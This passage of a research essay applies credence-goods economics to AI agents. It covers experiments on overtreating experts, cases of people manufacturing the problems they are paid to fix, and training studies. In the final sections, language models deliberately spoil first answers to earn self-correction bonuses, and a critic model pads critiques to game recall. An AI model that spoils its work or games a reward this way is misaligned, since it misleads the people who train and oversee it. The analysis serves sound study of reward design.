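Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 students and split them into groups of eight, with four sellers and four customers in each. The students played 16 rounds for real money, earning 14 euros on average. The experiment had 16 versions, which differed in whether there was liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and a way for customers to recognise a seller they had met before. The table gives the results, in percent, for the versions without competition or recognisable sellers. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

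| | Neither protection | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers who traded | 45 | 82 | 50 | 82 |
| Efficiency | 18 | 84 | 16 | 81 |
| Undertreatment | 53 | Impossible | 60 | Impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Overcharging | 88 | 75 | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability had roughly the effect the theory predicted, but verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency, mainly because sellers didn't post the predicted equal-margin prices. With verifiability alone, only about 4 percent of price lists had equal margins. The most common list was 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest, but which earns the seller twice as much from the cheap treatment as from the expensive one.

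Sellers whose prices did give them equal margins still overtreated in 40 percent of the cases where the cheap treatment would have been enough, compared with 5 percent across all price lists. Kerschbamer and Sutter's survey of such experiments, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2017), attributes this to how sellers felt about their customers' earnings. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller makes 2 either way, but the customer is left with 6 after the cheap treatment and 2 after an unnecessary expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer will therefore overtreat. In a follow-up with 128 participants, less than a quarter behaved as if they cared only about their own earnings.

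An incentive scheme that makes someone indifferent can therefore fail because of even a very weak motive. In a coding agent, a slight tendency to make changes would be enough.

The low overtreatment rates in the table are weak evidence that experts resist the temptation to overtreat, because about 95 percent of price lists in these versions gave sellers a larger margin on the cheap treatment. Overtreating would have cost them money. With verifiability, competition and recognisable sellers, overtreatment rose from 5 to 19 percent, while undertreatment fell from 60 to 36 percent. A plausible reason is that customers notice when a treatment fails but not when it was unnecessary, so a seller who wants them to return has more reason to overtreat than to undertreat.

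Without liability or verifiability, competition raised the share of customers who traded from 45 to 73 percent and cut the average price of the expensive treatment from 7.3 to 5.7, but undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 percent. Kerschbamer and Sutter call that rise significant, while the original paper found no clear-cut effect of competition on undertreatment.

Many sellers were more honest than the theory predicted. With neither protection in place, 27 percent gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although nobody could have forced them to.

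Students may not behave like people who repair things for a living. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a version of the experiment in which 96 car mechanics played the sellers. The mechanics responded to liability and verifiability much as 140 students had, but gave more unnecessary treatments. The difference shrank over the rounds until it was no longer significant. The mechanics may have overtreated out of habit, since their customers at work complain about insufficient repairs but rarely detect excessive ones. The habit may then have faded because the game didn't reward it.

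### Undercover customers

Observational figures on unnecessary work are hard to interpret. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may hesitate to sell needless operations to people who would recognize that they are needless, but doctors' families may also differ in health from other patients. Field experiments avoid this difficulty by sending experts a case whose correct treatment the researchers know.

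Henry Schneider's 2012 study of car repair covered 91 undercover visits to garages. As Kerschbamer and Sutter report, he prepared a car with a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light, then asked each mechanic for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price. About 30 percent of cases involved completely unnecessary repairs, and in about 80 percent the mechanic missed at least one of the real defects.

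The second figure makes the first harder to interpret, because a mechanic who overlooks a loose battery cable may honestly blame some other part. Schneider also varied whether the customer seemed likely to return. On some visits the driver had boxes in the back of the car and said he was moving away, and on others he gave a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. The prospect of repeat business lowered the average diagnosis fee from $59.75 to $37.70 but didn't change the recommended repairs or their price. Honest mistakes could explain this result, but so could mechanics thinking that no customer would ever find out. The study measured how often mechanics proposed needless work, but couldn't show whether they believed the work was needed.

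Sellers who are unsure of a diagnosis can provide worse treatment even if they are no less honest. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) modelled sellers who can't be sure what is wrong and then tested the model in a laboratory. In both the theory and the experiment, uncertainty reduced trade and made sellers less likely to provide the right treatment.

A test of Austrian computer repair shops largely removed that uncertainty. Kerschbamer, Sutter and a colleague bought identical refurbished computers and tampered with one of the two memory modules in each. The computers then wouldn't start and displayed an unambiguous error message that any competent repairer should understand. Undercover customers took them to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in the country. Every customer asked for a bill, and at randomly chosen shops the customer added that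 it was for an insurance company.

The average price was 70 euros without insurance and 129 euros with it. The university's IT department then checked what the shops had done to the computers. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary work or parts, which appeared only when the customer mentioned insurance. The other two thirds came from shops billing for more time, about 30 extra minutes on average, for a repair that takes 10 to 15 minutes.

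Random assignment makes it unlikely that the insured customers happened to get worse repairers, so this is much stronger evidence of a response to incentives than the garage visits. In a survey, repair shops mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about the cost. The experiment had a smaller limitation of its own. Nobody watched the repairs, so the researchers had to infer from the bills and the simplicity of the fault that the extra time was mostly fictitious. Three shops said the computer couldn't be repaired, which left 58 prices to compare.

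Neither experiment tested what an expert does when there is nothing to repair. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel came closest in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), when they sent one test patient to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. He had a shallow spot of decay confined to the enamel, which needed no filling according to national guidelines and four reference dentists. He brought the same X-ray to every visit and asked for an examination, a recommendation and a cost estimate.

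Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 percent, recommended fillings. Each proposed between one and six, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. Recommending a filling for the shallow spot would exaggerate a real problem. But that one spot can't account for fillings in so many different teeth, so some of the recommendations must have been for problems that didn't exist. The variation in the teeth they named doesn't by itself show whether those dentists were careless or dishonest.

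Dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend unnecessary fillings. Each additional day that a patient would have to wait for an appointment was associated with a fall of more than one percentage point in the chance of such a recommendation. Free time doesn't make an X-ray harder to read, so pure error is a less likely explanation. However, the researchers didn't assign the waiting times, and less competent dentists may attract fewer patients. The dentists' general price level had no significant effect. Gottschalk and colleagues argue that a dentist with a free hour gains from any treatment with a positive margin, however small. For the same reason, equal margins don't protect a customer who needs no treatment.

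The patient told some dentists that he had also sent his X-ray to an online service for a diagnosis, but this had no significant effect overall. Gottschalk and colleagues cite an earlier study of Chinese hospitals in which test patients complained of flu-like symptoms. But there, when a patient signalled that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, the share who received a prescription fell from 64 to 39 percent. Patients can learn a general rule about antibiotics, but they need a dentist to judge a particular tooth. The Swiss experiment couldn't test undertreatment because it would have been unethical to leave a real patient without necessary care. It also recorded only recommendations, since the patient never had the fillings done.

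### Does the payment cause it?

In a second experiment in Chinese hospitals, a researcher named Lu varied the doctor's financial stake and the patient's insurance separately. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that doctors were randomly told whether the patient was insured and whether the patient would buy the prescribed drugs from them or elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the drug spending wrote prescriptions that cost 43 percent more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors with no financial stake didn't respond to insurance. The extra cost therefore required both a payment to the doctor and a patient who seemed unlikely to object.

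Overcharging followed a similar pattern in Athens taxis. In 400 undercover rides that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 17 percent more likely to pay too much. Detours, the taxi version of overtreatment, didn't become more common. Across several trades, then, studies have found that experts exploit customers who don't watch the bill, though the form of the fraud varies.

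Payment to the expert isn't the only cause of unnecessary work. Gottschalk and colleagues cite an audit of Indian health care in which 70 percent of providers gave an unnecessary treatment, with high rates in both public and private practice. Removing a reward for unnecessary work may therefore leave much of it in place.

### Software agents in the expert's place

Economists have begun to study language models in these markets. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets in which models act as agents, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) extends the credence-goods experiment to generative AI. In the latter, experts compete for customers in a single round. With neither verifiability nor liability, self-interested experts would provide the cheap treatment whatever the fault and charge 3 for it. With verifiability, they would charge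 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, and treat honestly. With liability, they would charge 5 and always overcharge. The expert earns 1 on average in each case, while the customer gains 2 on average with neither protection and 5 with either one. These predictions are a baseline for testing models, since a model that treats customers properly with neither protection must be following something other than self-interest.

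In training, a software agent's reward can play the role of the expert's margin, even though the agent doesn't keep its earnings. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that for an expert with idle capacity and no other costs, equal margins require equal prices, because a long job displaces no other work. An agent whose reward doesn't count time or computing cost is in the same position. It would be indifferent between telling the truth and inflating or inventing a fault only if the reward were the same for a small repair, a large repair and a correct report that nothing is wrong. The ticket scheme gives no reward for such a report.

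Software already offers something close to both protections. Version control shows every change the agent made, which resembles verifiability, and automatic tests can reject repairs that don't work, which resembles liability. But neither shows whether the change was necessary. Under the model's logic, an agent that can't claim work it didn't do or pass off a failed repair can still overtreat. The laboratory figures for the two protections together offer little reassurance, because sellers chose prices that gave them little reason to overtreat.

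The human experiments are a poorer guide to how quickly an agent would adjust. The repair shops responded to a remark about insurance made at the counter. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a description of the payment in its prompt, and in Su's trials such descriptions had no detectable effect on how often models succeeded. An agent may instead resemble the mechanics, who seem to have carried a habit from one set of incentives into another. The mechanics' habit faded within 16 rounds, but an agent's policy does not update in this way once training has stopped, although the agent may still respond to instructions.

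People also show a kind of restraint that training could wear away in a model. In the first Athens taxi experiment, with 348 rides, drivers didn't overcharge foreign passengers in 77 percent of cases, even though they would have kept the money and were unlikely to meet the passenger again. A driver who gives up a few euros this way can be just as honest with the next passenger, but when a model's honest attempt scores lower than its other attempts at the same task, training makes that honest behaviour less likely next time.

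We can learn little from these experiments about experts who cause new faults. The laboratory sellers had no way to do so. The field researchers supplied the faults themselves or, in the dentists' case, sent a patient who needed no filling. They generally dealt with each expert only once, so a repairer who planted a fault to bring the customer back would have gained nothing.

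## Case reports of people who created what they were paid to remove

Outside the laboratory, some people have caused the problem they were paid to remove. The best-measured case concerns HFC-23, a gas that factories produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate thousands of times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a factory in a developing country could earn credits by cutting its emissions, then sell the credits to industrialised countries that needed to meet their own targets. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide. According to an environmental science textbook from Macmillan, a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed.

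According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At that price, a tonne of the gas that cost at most €11,700 to destroy brought in about €280,000.

A hypothetical factory spends €1,200 to make a tonne of refrigerant, sells it for €1,500, and produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying the waste earns 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each, and costs at most €351. The factory makes €300 on the refrigerant and about €3,160 on the waste, so it would make a profit even if it threw the refrigerant away. It also has a reason to avoid cleaner production, since halving the waste would cost it about €1,580 per tonne of refrigerant.

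The real sums seem to have been similar. In Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* (2011), a campaigner at the Environmental Investigation Agency said that Indian producers had reported earning twice as much from credits as from the refrigerant.

### More gas when the gas paid

The first prominent criticism was that the credits wasted money. Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, found that almost 30 percent of the credits on the market came from HFC-23. In Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), he noted that industrialised countries had spent billions of dollars on these credits, although upgrading a factory cost only about two million dollars. The countries overpaid badly, but a factory could have collected the money without producing any extra gas.

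To discourage factories from producing extra gas, the CDM admitted only those that had already made the refrigerant between 2000 and 2004, and it capped the credits each could receive. As a result, there were periods when a factory could earn nothing by destroying HFC-23. Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market specialist, found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in these periods than when they could claim credits for destroying it.

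Changes in demand for refrigerant might explain part of that difference, but they are a much poorer explanation of what happened in Russia, where factories earned credits under a related scheme called Joint Implementation. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied three projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, all three removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels. Higher demand would have raised output of both the waste gas and the main products, but Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two plants produced more waste gas without a matching increase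 in their main products.

Kollmuss acknowledged in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that researchers could point to the timing but couldn't prove fraud. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected their finding. But a factory that makes more waste because waste is profitable has induced the problem even if it followed every rule.

The factories produced the gas and earned the reward for destroying it, while the schemes' officials acted as judges. An inspector who visited the incinerator would have found nothing wrong, because the factory was destroying real gas. The evidence against the factories was the record of how much gas they had produced at different times.

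Carbon Pulse describes a study by the research institute Resources for the Future that offers some evidence on the other side. It found that the CDM gave some projects too many credits and others too few, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. That would matter a great deal for the climate, but it wouldn't show that individual factories ignored the incentive. The projects that received too many credits had increased their refrigerant production in 2001–2004, the years the CDM used as a baseline, though they may have done so only to meet demand. Still, a baseline meant to exclude new waste can encourage it if factories know in advance which years will count.

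In 2011 the CDM proposed cutting the credits for HFC-23 by two thirds. The Environmental Investigation Agency objected that this would leave the subsidy in place. The objection holds for the factory in the example, which would still receive €1,170 in credits per tonne of refrigerant and spend at most €351 on destruction, so the waste would remain more profitable than the product. The European Union barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. Carbon Pulse reports that 19 HFC-23 projects received over 540 million credits in total, around a third of all the credits the CDM issued. Mongabay notes that manufacturers in the United States and Europe captured and destroyed the gas voluntarily.

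### Rat tails and cobras

French officials in colonial Hanoi met a similar problem in 1902, which the historian Michael Vann described in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), drawing on colonial records. Rats had filled the city's new sewers and the officials feared plague, so they paid residents to kill them. They asked only for the tail as proof, which spared them from handling the carcasses.

Officials then noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, which left them free to breed. Health inspectors also discovered that people on the edge of the city were farming rats for the bounty, and the administration stopped paying.

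A tail proves only that someone had a rat, not that the rat was dead or came from the sewers. If the officials had demanded whole carcasses, they would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, but people could still have handed in farmed ones. Both tricks produced induced problems, one by leaving rats in place and the other by adding more.

In the better-known story, British officials in Delhi supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, so residents bred cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their worthless snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, and people now call this kind of backfiring incentive a "cobra effect".

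The evidence for the cobra story is weak. British authorities in India did pay bounties for venomous snakes, so the story is plausible, but it is usually told without a date, an official's name or a contemporary source. The mass release, which gives the story its moral, is especially doubtful. Hanoi is a better example because officials there saw the tailless rats and found the farms. But nobody knows what share of the tails came from farmed rats, so the size of the effect can't be estimated as it can from the factories' production records.

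### Selling protection from one's own attacks

Paras Jha and Josiah White ran ProTraf Solutions, a small company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through. In 2016, Jha, White and Dalton Norman created Mirai, malicious software that took control of poorly secured cameras, routers and video recorders. They infected around 300,000 devices and used them to launch denial-of-service attacks. All three pleaded guilty in December 2017.

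Court records firmly support the charge of extortion. According to the Justice Department (2017), Jha contacted an American company in August 2016, during an attack he was directing, and demanded payment to stop it. In another filing, the Justice Department said the network's purposes included attacking business competitors and extorting "protection money" from hosting companies.

The more specific claim that Jha and White tried to sell ProTraf's services to their own victims comes from journalists. Brian Krebs wrote on his security news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2017), that they would attack an organisation and then either demand money to stop or offer services they claimed were uniquely able to help. Dark Reading's *Trio faces up to five years in federal prison* (2017) reports that they offered protection to some of the victims. Neither account gives the number of victims who bought it.

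If the journalists are right, Jha and White caused a problem and offered to fix it. They didn't need to report it, since a company notices when its website goes down. The customer could easily confirm that the attack was real and that it stopped after payment, but would have had to trace the traffic to its source to discover the fraud.

After an attack from more than 175,000 Mirai devices knocked his own site offline in September 2016, Krebs spent four months investigating and named Jha and White in January 2017. Jha also admitted to attacking the network of Rutgers University, where he was a student, between 2014 and 2016. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the attacker publicly taunted the university and urged it to buy protection. It is unclear whether Jha hoped to sell that protection himself.

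### A scan that ignored the computer

Office Depot, an American office-supply chain, is the clearest case here of an invented problem. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the chain had used a free "PC Health Check" to sell repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars. The check began with four questions, such as whether the computer often crashed or ran slowly. If the customer answered yes to any, the program reported signs of malware, regardless of what was on the computer.

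Office Depot and Support.com, which supplied the software, agreed to pay a total of $35 million to settle the case, so no court tested the allegations at trial. According to the FTC, the shop both reported the problems and fixed them, so customers deciding whether to pay had little information besides the shop's own scan.

A scanning error can't explain a malware report that depended only on the customer's answers. Some shop assistants may have believed the results, but others didn't, since the FTC alleged that employees had complained to management as early as 2012. A person can therefore deliver a false report honestly if somebody else designed the tool that produced it. A coding agent could likewise pass on, in good faith, false warnings from a badly designed scanner.

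The Seattle television station KIRO exposed the practice in 2016 by taking new computers to several shops, where staff said some of the computers showed signs of infection. Researchers used the same method on the Swiss dentists, but a new computer leaves less room for honest disagreement than an X-ray does.

### The negotiator on both sides

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files so they can sell the key, which makes every attack an induced problem. In a case that US prosecutors brought in 2025, the attackers also had jobs helping ransomware victims.

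Ryan Goldberg worked at Sygnia, where he managed responses to cyberattacks, and Kevin Martin worked at DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. Frank on Fraud's *Ransomware's Inside Job* (2025) reproduces the indictment, which accused them and an unnamed third man of attacking five companies in 2023 with software from the criminal group BlackCat. They demanded from about $300,000 to $10 million. One victim, a medical device maker in Tampa, paid about $1.27 million. BlackCat's administrators were due 20 percent, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, and the three men split the rest, which comes to about $340,000 each.

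The third man was Angelo Martino, another negotiator at DigitalMint. *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations* (Thaler, 2026) reports that none of these five companies were DigitalMint's clients, correcting an earlier version of the article that said otherwise. The men's jobs gave them useful skills, but they made their money by selling the key, not by creating work for their employers.

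Martino's second scheme depended directly on his job. Five other BlackCat victims hired DigitalMint, which assigned him to negotiate for them. He told the attackers how much insurance the clients had and how much they were prepared to pay, and the attackers gave him a share of the ransoms. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* quotes a message in which he advised an attacker to "keep denying our offers" until he found out the client's limit. One client, a hospitality company, offered $1 million in a chat that DigitalMint could see, and eventually paid almost $16.5 million. The five clients paid $75.3 million in total.

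The clients already had a serious problem when they hired DigitalMint. Martino didn't exaggerate it to them, and he induced only the increase in the ransom, so the case doesn't fit neatly into any one kind of manufactured problem. Thaler also reports an allegation that Martino helped plan the attacks on these five clients. If that is true, he helped induce the entire problem. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes only his sale of confidential information about them.

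DigitalMint says that the client, the client's lawyers and the insurer all had to approve a negotiator's messages. Martino sent the damaging ones through a separate channel, so the messages they approved showed no sign of the fraud. The company told Thaler that it noticed nothing unusual until law enforcement contacted it in April 2025, two years after the scheme began. Sources had earlier told Thaler's publication that the collusion first came to light through the government's operation against BlackCat in December 2023.

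All three men pleaded guilty. A federal judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years in prison each in spring 2026, and Martino received 70 months that July. Authorities have seized $10 million of Martino's assets, and the court scheduled a hearing for September 17 to determine his restitution.

### No rate from caught cases

These cases prove that people do manufacture problems for money, and they show how. We can't infer from them how often it happens, because we know only about the schemes that somebody exposed. Four exposed cases would imply about eight schemes in total if investigators expose half of them, but about 4,000 if they expose one in a thousand. We also don't know how many repairers had the same opportunity and turned it down.

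The exposed cases are probably unusual, too. A journalist was investigating Mirai's creators after the attack on his site, and Martino was working with a gang the FBI was already pursuing. A programmer who plants one small bug and fixes it a week later would attract much less attention, because the bug would look like any other.

The HFC-23 studies come closest to giving a rate, because researchers could examine the records of whole projects without waiting for someone to catch an offender. All three Russian projects that Schneider and Kollmuss studied increased their output of waste gas. But the reward was exceptionally large, and researchers chose to study the scheme because its incentive looked dangerous, so the rate can't be applied to coding agents, or even to other factories. A rate for software has to come from records that include both honest and false reports, as the files of a bug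 bounty can.

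## Training experiments in which models spoil their own work or exploit rules

Researchers who train a language model choose its reward and can record everything it does, so they can look for manufactured problems without relying on cases that have come to light. The simplest setting to study is self-correction training, in which a model answers a question, is told to reconsider, and answers again. If the model is rewarded for improving its answer, it can induce a very small problem by answering wrongly on purpose, then earn the reward by correcting the mistake.

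### Paying for improvement

The best-known bonus of this kind comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), and the models it trained are long obsolete. The starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse when it reconsidered, solving 52.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt and 41.4 percent at the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning made both answers more accurate but didn't widen the gap between them, because the model came to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. Kumar and colleagues call this "collapse", and it is roughly the opposite of a model spoiling its own work.

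The SCoRe method counters collapse by adding a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second answer. r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second answers, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and α sets the size of the bonus. In the main phase of training, each correct answer also earns 1 point. Together, these rewards give the following totals.

| First answer | Second answer | Total | Total with α = 0.5 | Total with α = 10 |
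| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 1.5 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | 0.5 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deliberately giving a wrong first answer and then a right one earns more total reward than giving two right answers whenever α is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1 and used 10. At that setting, a model that could otherwise get both answers right would earn more on average by spoiling the first, even if it then corrected it only 19 percent of the time.

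The totals look even worse for a model that often changes correct answers to wrong ones. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash did this with about 30 percent of its correct first answers and corrected about 10 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, with α = 10, the total reward would average −1.3 after a correct first answer and about +1.1 after a wrong one. This comparison is rough because the problems the model gets right differ from those it gets wrong, and because SCoRe adds the bonus only after a first phase of training.

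The bonus resembles a potential-based one, which removes the gain from breaking and repairing, but it omits the bonus for a correct first answer. If the model also received α for going from no answer to a correct first answer, the bonuses would add up to α times r₂ whether or not the first answer was right. The total reward would then be 2 + α for a right answer that stays right and 1 + α for a spoiled answer that the model corrects.

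SCoRe avoids rewarding a spoiled first answer in a different way, by training each answer only on its own reward. The first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the bonus α for correcting it later never counts in its favour. If the first answer also received credit for the second answer's reward, discounted by γ, it would earn 1 + γ when both answers were right and γ(1 + α) when a wrong answer was followed by a right one. Spoiling the first answer would then earn more reward whenever γα was greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tried sharing credit this way with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, which puts γα just below that threshold, and the model collapsed into not correcting itself. They don't report a run that combined shared credit with α = 10.

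The first phase of SCoRe rewards only the second answer and penalises the model when its first answers drift from those of the original model. Kumar and colleagues added this penalty to prevent collapse, but it would also discourage the model from spoiling its first answers.

In the mathematics experiment, the model trained with the bonus got 60.0 percent of problems right at the first attempt and 64.4 percent at the second. The model trained without it got 60.0 and 62.6 percent. If the bonus had taught the model to spoil its first answers, first-attempt accuracy should have been lower with the bonus, so this result does not suggest spoiling. Neither does the result on a set of 164 programming problems, where first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of about two problems.

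The protection depends on how training assigns credit, which another team could easily change. A common method gives the whole attempt a single advantage, so it would credit the first answer with everything that follows. With α = 10, this would favour a wrong first answer.

Later designers have taken the risk seriously. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns that a model rewarded only for the difference between the scores of two attempts may degrade the first on purpose. Under that reward, a correct answer that stays correct earns nothing, so the model gains by spoiling its first answer and then fixing it, whatever the size of the bonus. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics chips, uses a weighted average of the first attempt's score and the best score across all attempts. If the first attempt had a weight of 0.7, for example,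 a correct first program would earn 1 and a spoiled one that the model later fixed would earn 0.3. A model that fails honestly still earns something for a repair, but it has nothing to gain by failing on purpose.

### A report of spoiling in training

In an appendix on reward hacking, Abbasloo and Cheng describe the exploit of degrading the first answer so that there is always something to correct, and they write that it "has been observed in this codebase". This is the most direct report of self-made errors among these studies, and it is good evidence that spoiling can arise in training. They don't say which reward produced the behaviour or how often it happened, and they give no transcript that would show whether the model could have answered correctly.

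They designed their published method, Self-Disagreement, with the exploit in mind. The model first answers a question. The same model, in a separate context, then argues against that answer whether or not it is right. Finally the model rules on whether the challenger's answer is correct and gives its own final answer. The challenger earns no reward. Leaving aside penalties for unreadable answers, the return is

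$$R = \beta c_S + 0.4\,c_v + w_T c_T - 0.5\,\text{cap} - 0.5\,\text{stub}$$

Here $c_T$ is 1 if the first answer is correct, $c_v$ is 1 if the ruling is correct, and $c_S$ is 1 if the final answer is correct. The capitulation term, "cap", is 1 if the model gives up a correct answer and ends on a wrong one. The stubbornness term, "stub", is 1 if the challenger was right but the model keeps its wrong answer or switches to another wrong one. The weight $w_T$ on the first answer is 1. The multiplier β is normally 1, but it is 2 when both the first answer and the challenger's answer are wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer by itself.

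The table works out three cases, each with a correct ruling, for the published weight and two lower ones.

| What happens | $w_T$ = 1 | $w_T$ = 0.5 | $w_T$ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first answer is right and the model keeps it | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| The first answer is wrong, the challenger is right, and the model corrects itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The first answer is wrong, the challenger is also wrong, and the model corrects itself | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

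With the published weight on the first answer, a model that spoils that answer loses a point if the challenger is right and breaks even if the challenger is wrong. If the first answer had no weight, the model would break even in one case and gain a point in the other, so it could gain by spoiling. The published weight is the lowest at which spoiling never gains points in these cases.

For weights in between, the outcome depends on the chance $x$ that the challenger is wrong. A model that spoils its answer and always recovers earns 1.4 + $x$ on average, while an honest model that keeps its answer earns 1.4 + $w_T$. Spoiling earns more when $x$ is greater than $w_T$. In training, the challenger was wrong on 62 percent of the questions that the model had answered wrongly. At that rate, a weight of 0.5 would be too low to deter spoiling. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower than 0.62,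 because questions that the model could have answered correctly are also easier for the challenger.

Abbasloo and Cheng compared seven versions of the reward, none of which set the first answer's weight to zero. One version comes fairly close to testing whether the incentive leads a model to spoil its first answers. It gave the first answer a weight of 0.5 and added 0.3 for a correction that the model made itself, so keeping a right answer earned 1.9, while spoiling it and recovering against a wrong challenger could earn 2.7. The first answers were right 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.0 percent under the published reward, a difference of one question in 327. Each version was trained only once and the results are from step 150, so they show only that the incentive doesn't always produce spoiling quickly.

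### What the checks can detect

Abbasloo and Cheng began by checking that training with Self-Disagreement didn't make a model's first answers less accurate. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way got 55.6 percent of its first answers right, against 54.1 percent for a version trained only to answer correctly in one pass. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9 and 37.0 percent. They call this a control rather than a result, because first answers improved in every version they trained.

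The researchers' second check was for copying. The model's final answer repeated the challenger's answer 69 percent of the time when the reward covered only the first answer, and about 40 percent of the time when it also covered the ruling. The researchers also checked that models weren't collecting reward through unreadable answers. They acknowledge that all these checks are one-sided, since a model that wrongly rejected every valid challenge would pass them.

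The accuracy check can also miss a modest amount of spoiling because it measures an average. If training improves first answers by five points and spoiling takes away two, accuracy still rises by three. Comparing versions with and without an incentive to spoil helps, but the versions also differ in other ways.

A more telling sign is how often the model corrects itself when both its first answer and the challenger's are wrong. A model that had withheld the right answer should often give it at this point, since doing so earns double credit. On a separate test with 17 challengers, the trained Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer in only 4.3 percent of such cases, up from 3.5 percent before training. The trained Gemma-2 9B did so in 3.8 percent, down from 10.1 percent. So nearly all of the wrong first answers were probably genuine mistakes. The test took place outside training, but a habit of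 giving wrong first answers on purpose should have carried over.

Abbasloo and Cheng also retrained both models with SCoRe, using α = 10 and separate rewards for each answer. Qwen3-8B's first answers were 55.3 percent correct, slightly better than with accuracy training. Gemma-2 9B's were 32.9 percent correct, about four points below the other trained versions. Spoiling first answers would produce such a gap, but there are simpler explanations. SCoRe held the first answers close to the original model's for half of the training run, about 5 percent of Gemma's first answers in training were unreadable, and the three runs differed a good deal from one another.

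Other training experiments measure how often a model repairs faults, but not how many it makes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a trained model and its untrained original the same 191 partial transcripts, each containing a faulty request to an outside tool. The trained model fixed the request at its next step in 41.4 percent of cases, compared with 27.2 percent for the original. Since both models faced the same errors, the trained one can't have done better by making easier errors for itself. But the comparison can't show whether the trained model makes more errors when it starts from scratch.

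*ReTerm* (2026) trained a command-line agent to recover from its own errors. The training mixed recovery tasks with ordinary ones, and reward rose on both. This is mildly reassuring, since training on recovery evidently didn't ruin ordinary performance. But an agent that makes errors and recovers may still finish the task, so researchers would also need to count the errors.

Failed runs may also go unpublished. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) complains that papers on these training methods leave out the failures. A team that notices its model spoiling answers will usually change the reward and publish the run that worked. Abbasloo and Cheng's single sentence on the problem may be typical of papers that do mention it.

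### Critics that write too many critiques

Self-correction experiments can reveal induced errors, but they provide little evidence about invented ones. The nearest case comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains models to criticise answers as people do. The researchers first rewarded the critic for recall, the share of human critiques that its own critiques matched. The critic learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

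If people made three criticisms of an answer, a critic that makes thirty has a recall of 100 percent as long as those three are among them, the same as a critic that makes only the three. A critic that is unsure which three people chose can score higher by adding more, because extra criticisms don't lower its recall. Rewarding an agent for the number of old bugs it finds again in a codebase would have the same flaw if nobody counted its false alarms.

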